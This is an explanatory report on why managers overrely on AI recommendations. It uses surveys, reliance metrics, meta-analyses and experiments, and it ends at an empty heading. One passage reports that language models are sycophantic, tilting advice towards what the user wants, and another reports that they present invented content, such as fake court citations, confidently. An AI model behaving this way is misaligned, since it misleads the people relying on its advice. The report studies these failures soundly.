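# Overreliance on AI in business decisions, and why written explanations often fail to prevent it

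## What it means to rely too much on an AI recommendation

Overreliance on AI means following an AI system's recommendations when they are wrong. Researchers in psychology, computer science and management were studying how much people rely on machines and advisers decades before chatbots appeared. The problem now also affects ordinary office work, because a manager can ask a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce text, such as the model behind ChatGPT, almost any question and get an answer with reasons. In experiments, people have often failed to notice errors in the AI's reasons and decide otherwise, though in principle they could. They have also often agreed with the AI more readily when it gave reasons, whether it was right or not.

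Suppose a Danish maker of coffee machines is deciding whether to start selling in Poland. The sales director gives an LLM the company's accounts, its price list and a few market reports, and asks for advice. The LLM starts with an analysis, in which it estimates how many machines Poles buy each year, compares rivals' prices and forecasts sales for five years. It then makes a recommendation, which is to enter next spring through a local distributor. It also gives a one-page written explanation: demand is growing, no rival is strong in the middle price range, and the distributor's margin still leaves a profit. The director then makes a decision. The outcome, two or three years later, is whether sales cover the cost of entry.

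Suppose the analysis contains a mistake. Its market size figure covers all small kitchen appliances, but the market for coffee machines is a fifth of that, and entry will lose money. The explanation still reads well. If the director approves the plan, she has overrelied on the AI. If she notices the mistake, or knows the trade too well to believe the figure, and keeps the firm out of Poland, her decision is an override, meaning one that departs from the AI's recommendation.

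### Following and overriding

There are four possible cases, because the recommendation may be right or wrong and the director may follow it or override it.

| | The director follows | The director overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance: the firm enters a market that pays | Underreliance: the firm stays out of a market that would have paid |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance: the firm enters a market that loses money | Appropriate reliance: the firm stays out and keeps its money |

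Appropriate reliance, which fills two of the cells, means following the AI where it is right and overriding it where it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means rejecting recommendations that are right. Researchers have long paired the two failures. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the pairing to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished the "misuse" of automation from its "disuse". Later work called underreliance "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or stop using a system altogether, sometimes because they once saw it make an error.

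The table shows why a firm cannot deal with overreliance just by telling its managers to be suspicious. A director who overrides every recommendation will never overrely, but will also reject all the good advice. A loss in Poland appears in the accounts, while the profit missed by staying out of a market does not, so a company that learns only from its visible mistakes will tend to notice overreliance and overlook the good advice it rejected.

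The table has only two choices, enter or stay out, but most business decisions have more. With more options, a person can be right to reject a recommendation and still make the wrong decision. If the director rejects the plan for a distributor and buys a Polish factory instead, she has overridden a wrong recommendation and made things worse.

Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance somewhat more widely, to include both accepting a wrong output and delegating to a system when one should not delegate at all, as when the director lets the LLM choose which countries the firm will consider. This report uses the narrower sense, following a recommendation that is wrong, partly because that is what most experiments can count. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish overreliance, a failure in a particular instance, from overdependence, a settled habit of substituting the machine's process for one's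 own judgement. Either can occur without the other. A director who consults the LLM about everything has become dependent on it, but she overrelies only when she follows a wrong recommendation.

### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though in everyday talk the two mean much the same thing. Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects well of somebody or something. Reliance is what a person then does. Overreliance is defined only by behavior, so a director who feels uneasy about an LLM but signs the plan it recommended is still relying on it.

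The distinction between trust and reliance matters because people can rely on a system without trusting it. Ibrahim and colleagues find that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload, avoid a risk or find out what it can do. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports on a survey of American office workers who use AI, run by Charter, a workplace research and media company. Executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use AI outputs that they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake, though this is his guess. These executives rely on outputs they don't trust, so a firm that tried to reduce their reliance by making them more sceptical would be encouraging doubt they already have.

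Organisations show a similar gap between using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) and trusting them. *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (Semafor, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said that AI agents play some part in decisions at their workplace, but only 66% said that they trusted such agents.

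Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself, is one possible cause of overreliance. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on pilots and automated cockpits. A person with this bias will overrely on a machine when it is wrong, but people also overrely for other reasons. The director may have had only ten minutes to read the analysis, or she may have read it closely and found a false argument convincing. Her firm may treat the system as an authority, which suggests to everyone that checking is unnecessary. Overreliance alone therefore does not show that someone has automation bias.

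### What language models change

Most research on reliance has studied simpler advice. In these experiments, an older AI system predicts a label, such as whether a borrower will repay, and a person accepts or rejects it. An LLM's answer seldom takes that form. In the Polish case, the market estimate is wrong but the comparison of rivals' prices may be sound, and a sensible director would reject the first and keep the second. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the harder case of a person choosing between two options who accepts the LLM's argument for one and then picks the other. It is unclear whether she relied on it. An LLM may also argue for both sides or recommend nothing. And a manager rarely asks only once. She objects to the first answer, gets a revision, and asks for a version with lower costs, and after ten rounds it is difficult to say which ideas were hers.

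The advice and the reasons for it also come from the same system. When the director reads that Polish demand will support the new product, she is reading a restatement of the mistaken market figure. One error can produce both the recommendation and the explanation, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right. A colleague who had worked in Warsaw would bring independent knowledge. LLMs also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user more than the facts warrant. If the director's question shows that she would like to enter Poland, the answer may lean that way and look like independent support.

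The prose itself can also encourage overreliance. People ordinarily take a clear, well-organised and confident memo as some evidence that its author knows the subject, and with human authors it often is. This inference fails with LLMs because they write invented content in the same assured style as correct content. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, unaware that an LLM had made them up. Training contributes to the problem, because human raters, whose preferences help shape these models, often favour answers that sound confident whether or not they are correct. Readers also take a plain statement with no "perhaps" in it as a confident one, so an answer can mislead them without claiming to be certain.

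Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that overreliance will fade as models improve, because the errors of a more capable system are harder to detect. They may well be right about detection, but it does not follow that better models lead to worse decisions. If a model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and a manager catches half of the errors, she makes ten bad decisions. A better model might be wrong in only four cases, all so plausible that she catches none. She then overrelies more, because she follows every wrong recommendation instead of half of them, but she makes only four bad decisions. The total damage is also smaller, provided that the four remaining errors are no more harmful than the ones they replaced, which may not hold if one of them leads the company to enter a market on a false premise.

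### How common the practice is

Surveys are strong evidence that many managers use AI to make decisions, but much weaker evidence of how often this leads them to make mistakes.

In August 2026, Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of the 2,952 employees without managerial duties. Among the 1,547 managers one level below the executives, the share was 34.8%, which is no real difference in a sample of this size. The difference seems to be between people who manage others and people who do not. Everyone in the sample already used AI at work, so the figures cannot represent executives in general.

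As Peck points out, the survey measured whether executives say they trust AI, not whether they follow its advice in important decisions. Their stated trust is also hard to interpret, because trusting AI over oneself is a mistake only when one's own judgement is better, and on some questions it will not be. Some executives in both the 16.3% and the 83.7% may therefore trust AI the right amount. Elliott gives an example that is more worrying than the percentages, in which a finance chief puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on the result, even though she knows the context and has spent weeks on the work.

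A survey of UK business leaders by GWI, which sells consumer research, comes closer to measuring overreliance as defined above. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reported the results in November 2026 without giving the sample size. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of the leaders, and 56% said they had based an important decision on something an AI told them, only to find out afterwards that it was wrong or misleading. Financial losses as a result were reported by 26%. If the leaders remember correctly, these are cases in which somebody followed a wrong output. But the 56% is a share of leaders, whereas overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. The survey would count a leader who caught 99 errors and missed one the same as a leader who missed all 100.

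The third survey is smaller and older. Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, commissioned it from the agency 3Gem, and CMOtech UK dates it to the second half of 2025, with 200 UK business leaders taking part. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62% use AI to make the majority of their decisions, 46% rely on it more than on colleagues' advice, and 70% second-guess their own judgement when it conflicts with an AI recommendation. The 62% figure is less certain than the others because Confluent's own page on the survey, *Quick Thinking 2.0*, says only that these leaders use AI "to make their decisions", without mentioning a majority. It adds that 59% still frequently rely on gut instinct. The 70% figure is the most interesting because it concerns the moment when a leader would have to override the AI. But good advice should also make people reconsider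 their judgement. Second-guessing does harm only if the leader then follows a wrong recommendation, and the survey gives no figure for how often that happens.

GWI and Confluent are vendors that stand to gain from the answers. GWI's chief executive concluded that firms need fresh evidence from real people, which GWI supplies. Confluent found that 91% of leaders would feel more confident in AI that ran on real-time data, and that 85% were looking to hire a dedicated data streaming engineer, though the second figure reflects the questionnaire more than it reflects British business leaders. Sponsors with other products get different results. The Financial Times, which sells information that readers can trust, found business leaders wary of AI, with 77% verifying information across several sources more than they used to, according to Decision Marketing's *UK bosses say data trust is a must*.

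Self-reports of how often people check AI output vary widely. In Charter's survey, 81% of executives and 71% of workers said they always or usually fact-check it before using it. In GWI's, 29% of leaders said they verify it "most of the time", and another 36% said they check it with a different AI tool. In a survey of 2,000 UK workers commissioned by the training company O'Reilly, 24% said they verify answers before proceeding, according to TechRadar's *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*. Some of the gap must come from asking different people different questions. But it is also easy to claim to check, and "checking" can mean anything from rebuilding a forecast to reading it twice.

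Records of actual use don't depend on people's memories, but they have other limits. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) classified more than 100,000 conversations with its workplace assistant, Copilot, and found that 49% supported cognitive work such as analysing information, solving problems and evaluating. This confirms that employees use LLMs for the kind of thinking that goes into decisions, but not what they decided. Ibrahim and colleagues used three LLMs to search 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The number of such cases grew as AI spread, and their share of all incidents did not fall over the decade. The researchers acknowledge that the known harms from LLMs are often isolated cases, which they attribute partly to the lack of good ways to measure overreliance.

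To count cases of overreliance, you have to know which recommendations were wrong, and surveys and conversation logs don't normally include that information. Experimenters can use tasks whose answers they already know. In a Lancaster University study that ITPro mentions alongside the Confluent figures, Sophie Nightingale and her colleagues asked people to tell real faces from synthetic ones. People with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart, but only when their guidance came from an AI rather than a human.

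## When following a wrong recommendation is a mistake, and how it is measured

Following a wrong recommendation is sometimes the right decision. Suppose an LLM is right in 95% of cases of a certain kind, a manager's own judgement is right in 70% of them, and nothing about the current case looks unusual. If she follows the LLM and it turns out to be wrong, her decision was not a mistake, because overriding the LLM would have been more likely to lead to a bad outcome.

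The usual measure of overreliance does not account for this difference. If the manager follows the same LLM in 100 such cases, she accepts all five of its wrong recommendations. Her overreliance is 100%, even though no other policy open to her would have produced more right decisions. In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed grading reliance by strategy instead of outcome. On their view, a person relies appropriately if she goes with whichever she could expect to do better, herself or the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method of calculation.

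Whether following a wrong recommendation is a mistake depends largely on what the person could have known. If the table behind the LLM's mistaken Polish market figure had "small kitchen appliances" in the heading, the sales director could have noticed the problem, and following the recommendation was an error of judgement. If the figure came from a faulty survey that the whole trade believed, she was unlucky.

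Whether following a recommendation is a mistake also depends on the stakes. If a successful entry into a small market earns €1 million and a failed one loses €30 million, following a recommendation to enter that has a 95% chance of being right still loses €0.55 million on average. For this reason, Guo and colleagues score decisions by their payoff.

### A hundred decisions

Overreliance can fall while decisions get worse. For example, suppose three managers each face the same 100 yes-or-no decisions, all equally important. The LLM is right in 80 of them, and each manager alone would be right in 70. Because each decision has only two options, a manager who overrides the LLM is right only when the LLM is wrong.

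| | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | Right recommendations overridden (of 80) | Right decisions | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always follows** | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| **Selective** | 10 | 5 | 85 | 50% | 6% |
| **Suspicious** | 12 | 16 | 76 | 40% | 20% |

The suspicious manager catches more of the LLM's errors than the selective manager, so a firm that tracked only overreliance would rate her the better of the two. But she also makes nine more bad decisions, and would have done better to follow the LLM blindly. When all decisions matter equally, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong. Ten of the selective manager's 15 overrides were of wrong recommendations, compared with 12 of the suspicious manager's 28.

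### Following too often, and following in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between the AI's recommendation and the person's own first answer. Only disagreements count, because when the two agree there is nothing to choose. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker, who makes the best possible use of the information available at the time, and divide the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

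With some added detail, the hundred decisions can illustrate both losses. The LLM and the manager's first answer are both right in 58 cases and both wrong in 8. They disagree in the other 34, where the LLM is right 22 times and the manager 12 times. The manager can also see how old the LLM's data are, which is a useful clue. In 15 of the disagreements the data are old, and the manager is right 12 times and the LLM 3 times. In the other 19 the LLM is always right. The ideal decision-maker would override the LLM in the 15 disagreements with old data, follow it in the rest, and get 58 + 12 + 19 = 89 decisions right.

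The selective manager gets 85 decisions right. She overrides the LLM 15 times, which is the ideal number, but she accepts some advice based on old figures and rejects some based on fresh ones. All four of her extra mistakes are therefore discrimination loss. The suspicious manager gets 76 right, 13 below the ideal. She overrides in all 15 cases with old data and in 13 more where the LLM is right. Nobody who overrode 28 times could have chosen the cases better, so her whole shortfall is reliance loss. Guo and colleagues express these losses as fractions of the most that the combination could add, which here is the nine decisions between the LLM's 80 and the ideal 89.

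The suspicious manager relies on the LLM too little. She sides with it in only 6 of the 34 disagreements, when the ideal is 19. The usual measure still gives her an overreliance of 40% because she accepts 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, although in those eight cases she had made the same mistake herself before she saw the advice. Guo and colleagues point out the same contradiction in published research. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she seems to rely on it too little, but researchers who count the errors she accepted conclude that she relies on it too much.

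In real experiments, discrimination loss can be by far the larger of the two. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected overreliance, and the participants did follow the AI somewhat too often. But most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have helped them much.

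The estimate of the ideal score is generous, however. Every question in such a study is different, so researchers cannot tell from the data how often the AI is right on questions exactly like a given one. In the main analysis, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answers, so some of the discrimination loss may come from cases that nobody could have told apart. Guo and colleagues still reached the same conclusions with a stricter estimate that groups similar cases.

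In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some learned the AI's overall accuracy, and others saw a heatmap of the words behind its verdict. Guo and colleagues found about the same reliance loss in both groups, but less discrimination loss in the group that learned the accuracy. One might instead expect information about overall accuracy to reduce reliance loss, and clues about particular cases to reduce discrimination loss.

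### The usual experiment

To tell whether a person disagreed with the AI, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw its advice. In the usual experiment, participants therefore answer a question, see the AI's advice, and answer again. If someone first chose B and switched to C after the AI advised C, she relied on the advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran such an experiment with 400 people recruited online. Each answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, with advice from GPT-4o, a leading LLM at the time. On the LSAT questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% of the time with advice. If they had always picked the better of their own answer and GPT-4o's, they would have reached 62.1%. The researchers made the advice right about half of the time, so participants who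 always copied it would have scored around 50%. Like the suspicious manager, the group did better with advice than alone, but worse than the adviser.

Estimates need a different measure, because people often move part of the way towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 400 beans, reads advice of 600 and settles on 500 has moved half of the distance, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5. Bo and colleagues' participants moved towards the advice in 79.7% of trials, moved more than halfway in 60.7%, and adopted it almost completely in 32.7%. Business forecasts are also estimates, so a claim that managers rely on AI forecasts "most of the time" means little without a threshold for how much movement counts as reliance.

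The three-step design differs from office work in its first step, where people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Bo and colleagues included this step because online participants with no stake in a question may otherwise accept whatever they see. It suits a student who tries a problem and then checks it with a chatbot, but the sales director asked the LLM for an analysis before she had formed a view on Poland. Answering first may also change how people use advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. The three-step experiment may therefore understate how much people overrely when they read the AI's answer first.

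Advice that is wrong half of the time gives researchers enough errors to count, but a firm would soon drop an adviser that bad. A manager with a better adviser has less reason to expect errors and might catch a smaller share of them. The rates from such experiments are therefore most useful for comparing one arrangement with another, and are poor forecasts of what a company will lose. Participants also had little at stake, since Bo and colleagues paid them $1.28 plus a bonus of at most 26 cents for right answers.

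### Whether people and AI decide better together

Complementarity means that the human and the AI together decide better than either would alone. The selective manager achieves it, because her 85 beats both the LLM's 80 and the 70 she would score alone. The suspicious manager achieves only what researchers call augmentation, because her 76 beats her own 70 but not the LLM's 80. Augmentation may be enough for a firm if the law requires a human to decide, but otherwise the firm would do better to let the LLM decide alone.

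*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons in total. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, so that tasks with different units can be compared. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27.

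The average includes both gains and losses. When humans were better than the AI, the combination beat humans alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same kind of AI advice on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

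These losses do not show that people followed the AI too much. A hotel review is either genuine or fake, so each override either corrected an error or introduced one. People ended up four percentage points below the AI, so they must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Where the AI is more accurate than a firm's managers, the firm can lose a lot through bad overrides, even if the managers also miss errors they could have caught.

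Most of these experiments were done before people commonly used LLMs for advice. An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). As of 26 October 2026, it included 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The newer systems have evidently not solved the problem, although many of the experiments must have used models weaker than today's, because peer review takes time.

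The second figure is much less certain than the first. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone, so most of this research does not show whether a firm would do better without the human. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. The update also relied on AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI from a different company agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude a paper after a full reading. Still, the result matches that of 2024, even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

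People might also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Most of the experiments gave participants little help, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right, in learning when to trust the AI. Studies that gave such feedback found somewhat better joint results, but the difference is tentative, and those studies may have differed in other ways. A manager who approves small loans will eventually see which borrowers repay, but the sales director has to wait two or three years to find out how her decision about Poland turned out, and by then the LLM she consulted will probably have been replaced.

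### Counting the same evidence twice

A second opinion is worth most when it rests on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%, because healthy people are much more common. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

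Now suppose the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and flags exactly the patients she flags. Its agreement adds no evidence, so the chance is still 6.5%. If she takes it for an independent opinion, she will put the chance at 83.1%. Treating two sources as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect. The sales director risks this mistake when she gives the LLM the market reports she has already read and then feels reassured by its agreement.

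Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of the mistake. A person and an AI each hold some pieces of evidence about an unknown quantity, such as next year's sales, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Let h be the precision of the person's evidence, meaning how tightly it pins down the answer, a that of the AI's evidence, and p that of what everyone knew beforehand. The person's expected squared error is 1/(p + h) alone, and the AI's is 1/(p + a). If the person combines the two as though they were independent, her error is

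1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a.

The first term is the error she would have if the evidence really were separate. The second is the error added by overlap, which arises partly because the AI has less to add and partly because she counts the shared evidence twice. The table applies the model to a person whose own evidence is as precise as the common knowledge (p = h = 1). Lower numbers are better.

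| Overlap | Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Together, allowing for overlap | Together, neglecting overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

When the person and the AI share little evidence, ignoring the overlap does almost no harm, and even an AI much less accurate than the person helps her. With 80% overlap, the same weak AI could at best reduce her error from 0.50 to 0.49, and counting the shared evidence twice raises it to 0.53. In the last row, the AI is more accurate than she is. The firm could get an error of 0.45 by using the AI alone, but her error after consulting it is 0.50, the same as without it.

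In this model, an AI that shares less than half of its evidence with the person always helps her. If it shares more than half, a weak AI makes her perform worse, and only a strong enough one makes her perform better. When the overlap is very high, above 75% for the person in the table, the two together cannot beat both the person and the AI working alone, however able the AI is. Better models do not necessarily reduce the overlap. If an AI improves by drawing more evidence from the same pool, such as text on the web, the share that the person already knows stays roughly the same. Amin and colleagues conclude that if people never learn to allow for overlap, a sufficiently good AI will do better alone than with their help.

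The paper contains no experiment of its own, though it cites earlier ones in which people neglected correlation, including a study of radiologists who used AI predictions. The model assumes that the person knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are and misjudges only the overlap, whereas real managers misjudge all three. Nobody yet knows whether the overlap in a typical business decision is 20% or 80%, which, in this model, determines whether the advice helps.

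Correlation neglect is also hard to detect in the usual experiment. If the director and the LLM both favour Poland because of the same report, researchers who follow the standard method exclude the case because the two agree. In Bo and colleagues' study, this removed about an eighth of the answers. Yet the agreement may make the director confident enough to sign a five-year lease on a warehouse when she would otherwise have started with a trial. On a committee, the false reassurance can spread if several members have consulted the same model.

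Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) similarly trained an LLM by rewarding it for pointing out facts that would improve the best decision available to someone who had already seen the recommendation. A written explanation that only restates the recommendation would get no reward by that standard.

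## How managers and professionals come to depend on unreliable analyses

People usually come to depend on an unreliable adviser through a series of decisions that can each seem reasonable at the time. The Danish sales director asks an LLM about Poland because it will answer within a minute and nobody in her office knows the market. The answer looks like the work of a good consultant. She has little time to check it before the board meets on Thursday, and the LLM's last three analyses were sound.

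Each of these circumstances could make her less likely to notice that the market figure is wrong, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Experiments show clearly that people often adopt an answer when one is available, and there is good evidence that they make less effort when they believe an AI is accurate. The effect of deadlines is less clear, and the claim that polished text persuades people rests mostly on inference.

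### An answer that is already there

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles each, all with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could open a chat with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short rationale in both cases. Participants could ignore its advice or never ask for it.

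In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use a GPT-4o chat, which they opened on just over half of the puzzles. They followed GPT-4o 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chat got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including the puzzles on which they never opened it.

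An overreliance rate of 80% overstates the harm, because many participants would have made the same mistake unaided. Wrong advice lowered the share of right answers by 14.3 percentage points, although participants asked for it on only 52.8% of the puzzles. By a rough calculation, which assumes the chat made no difference when participants didn't open it, the drop was about 27 points when they did. So in 100 consultations where GPT-4o was wrong, participants followed it about 80 times, but would have avoided only about 27 of those errors without it.

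Access to the chat also raised people's average self-rated confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Accuracy rose too, because the right advice helped more than the wrong advice hurt, but only from about 46% to 51%, roughly half the increase in confidence. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They also propose that AI is a third system of thought, alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described.

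However, the experiments measured people's answers, while surrender describes how they think. Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer that a participant followed as surrender and every successful override as offloading. By that rule, a participant who worked through GPT-4o's rationale for a wrong answer and found it convincing had surrendered. Some participants who followed wrong answers surely accepted them without thinking, but others may have thought about the puzzle and made the mistake it tends to produce.

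People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. In the first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between participants. Those who did better on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often. But Shaw and Nave measured these traits without changing them, so something else may explain both the trust and the errors.

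Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents these findings as important for anyone who manages people. Unlike managers at work, however, everyone solving the puzzles had to give an answer, with or without the chat, and this difference may matter a great deal. At work, the director could have told the board that she did not know how many coffee machines Poles buy, and asked for money for a market study. With an LLM she has a number, and the board may never learn that nobody knew. This is plausible, but the puzzles could not measure how often people use an AI's answer instead of admitting they don't know, because participants did not have that option.

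### Deadlines and rewards

Shaw and Nave changed the working conditions in two further experiments. In one, 228 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had unlimited time. In the other, 238 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 got neither rewards nor feedback. Everyone also answered one puzzle without the chat, and the last column below shows those results.

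| | Followed GPT-4o when it was right | Followed GPT-4o when it was wrong | Right without the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No time limit** | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| **30 seconds per puzzle** | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| **No reward or feedback** | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| **Reward and feedback** | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to follow wrong advice. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, they did find more surrender to wrong advice under time pressure, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Even then, time pressure mainly made people less able to find the right answer when they rejected GPT-4o's. In the cases where GPT-4o was wrong, successful overrides fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, while overrides that replaced one wrong answer with another rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. The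 share of cases in which people followed the wrong advice rose by only about 4 points.

An office deadline may well do more harm than the experiment's 30-second limit. That limit covered typing a question and reading the reply, so it made asking GPT-4o harder as well as thinking. For the sales director, asking takes a minute and rebuilding the market estimate takes a week, so a Thursday deadline rules out only the rebuilding. Ibrahim and colleagues argue more generally that people have limited time and attention, and may fall back on a model's output when a task demands more than they can give. That explanation is reasonable, but the 30-second experiment is weak support for it.

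Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. They cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from 80.0% to 57.7%. People also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at choosing when to follow it, not just more suspicious in general. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice, though. The reward and the feedback always came together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. This matters to a firm because it can pay for good decisions more easily than it can tell the director on the same afternoon whether the decision about Poland was a good one.

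### A good record

An AI that is usually right gives people less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). In the model, as an AI improves, a person's effort adds less to the result, so they put in less. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions overall if the lost effort would have helped more than the AI's improvement does.

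Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability (Ethan Mollick, *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so he could compare each judgement with a real score. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time.

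HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* reports that recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI. They spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. If performance means the share of right judgements, they started ten points behind and must have more than made up the difference through their own work.

Dell'Acqua's result concerns an AI that is good enough to make people relax but still makes errors they could have caught. It does not imply that firms should buy worse AI, and he does not recommend that. A recruiter who blindly follows an AI that is right 99% of the time makes one error in 100, and close reading can hardly improve on that.

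Dell'Acqua told the recruiters at the start how good their AI was, so his experiment shows that people make less effort when they believe an AI is accurate, but not that a run of early successes creates that belief. This seems likely, since people normally learn from experience whether to trust an adviser, but Dell'Acqua did not vary the order of the errors, and Shaw and Nave left it to chance. Overreliance also does not require a good record. Shaw and Nave's participants who received feedback still followed most of their chatbot's wrong advice, although it was wrong about half of the time. But they had only six puzzles on which to learn how unreliable it was.

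Early successes are weaker evidence than they seem. An LLM that is wrong in 30% of cases still gets three in a row right about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The first three analyses may also have been easier than the fourth. If all three were contract summaries, the director has learned little about how well the LLM forecasts Polish demand.

Over months, dependence can also weaken the skill a person needs to override the AI. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised the concern that physicians who used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding problems without it. That study was observational, so something other than the AI may have contributed. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which people who practise less become worse at judging when the AI is wrong, which gives them more reason to rely on it.

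### Professionals and polished work

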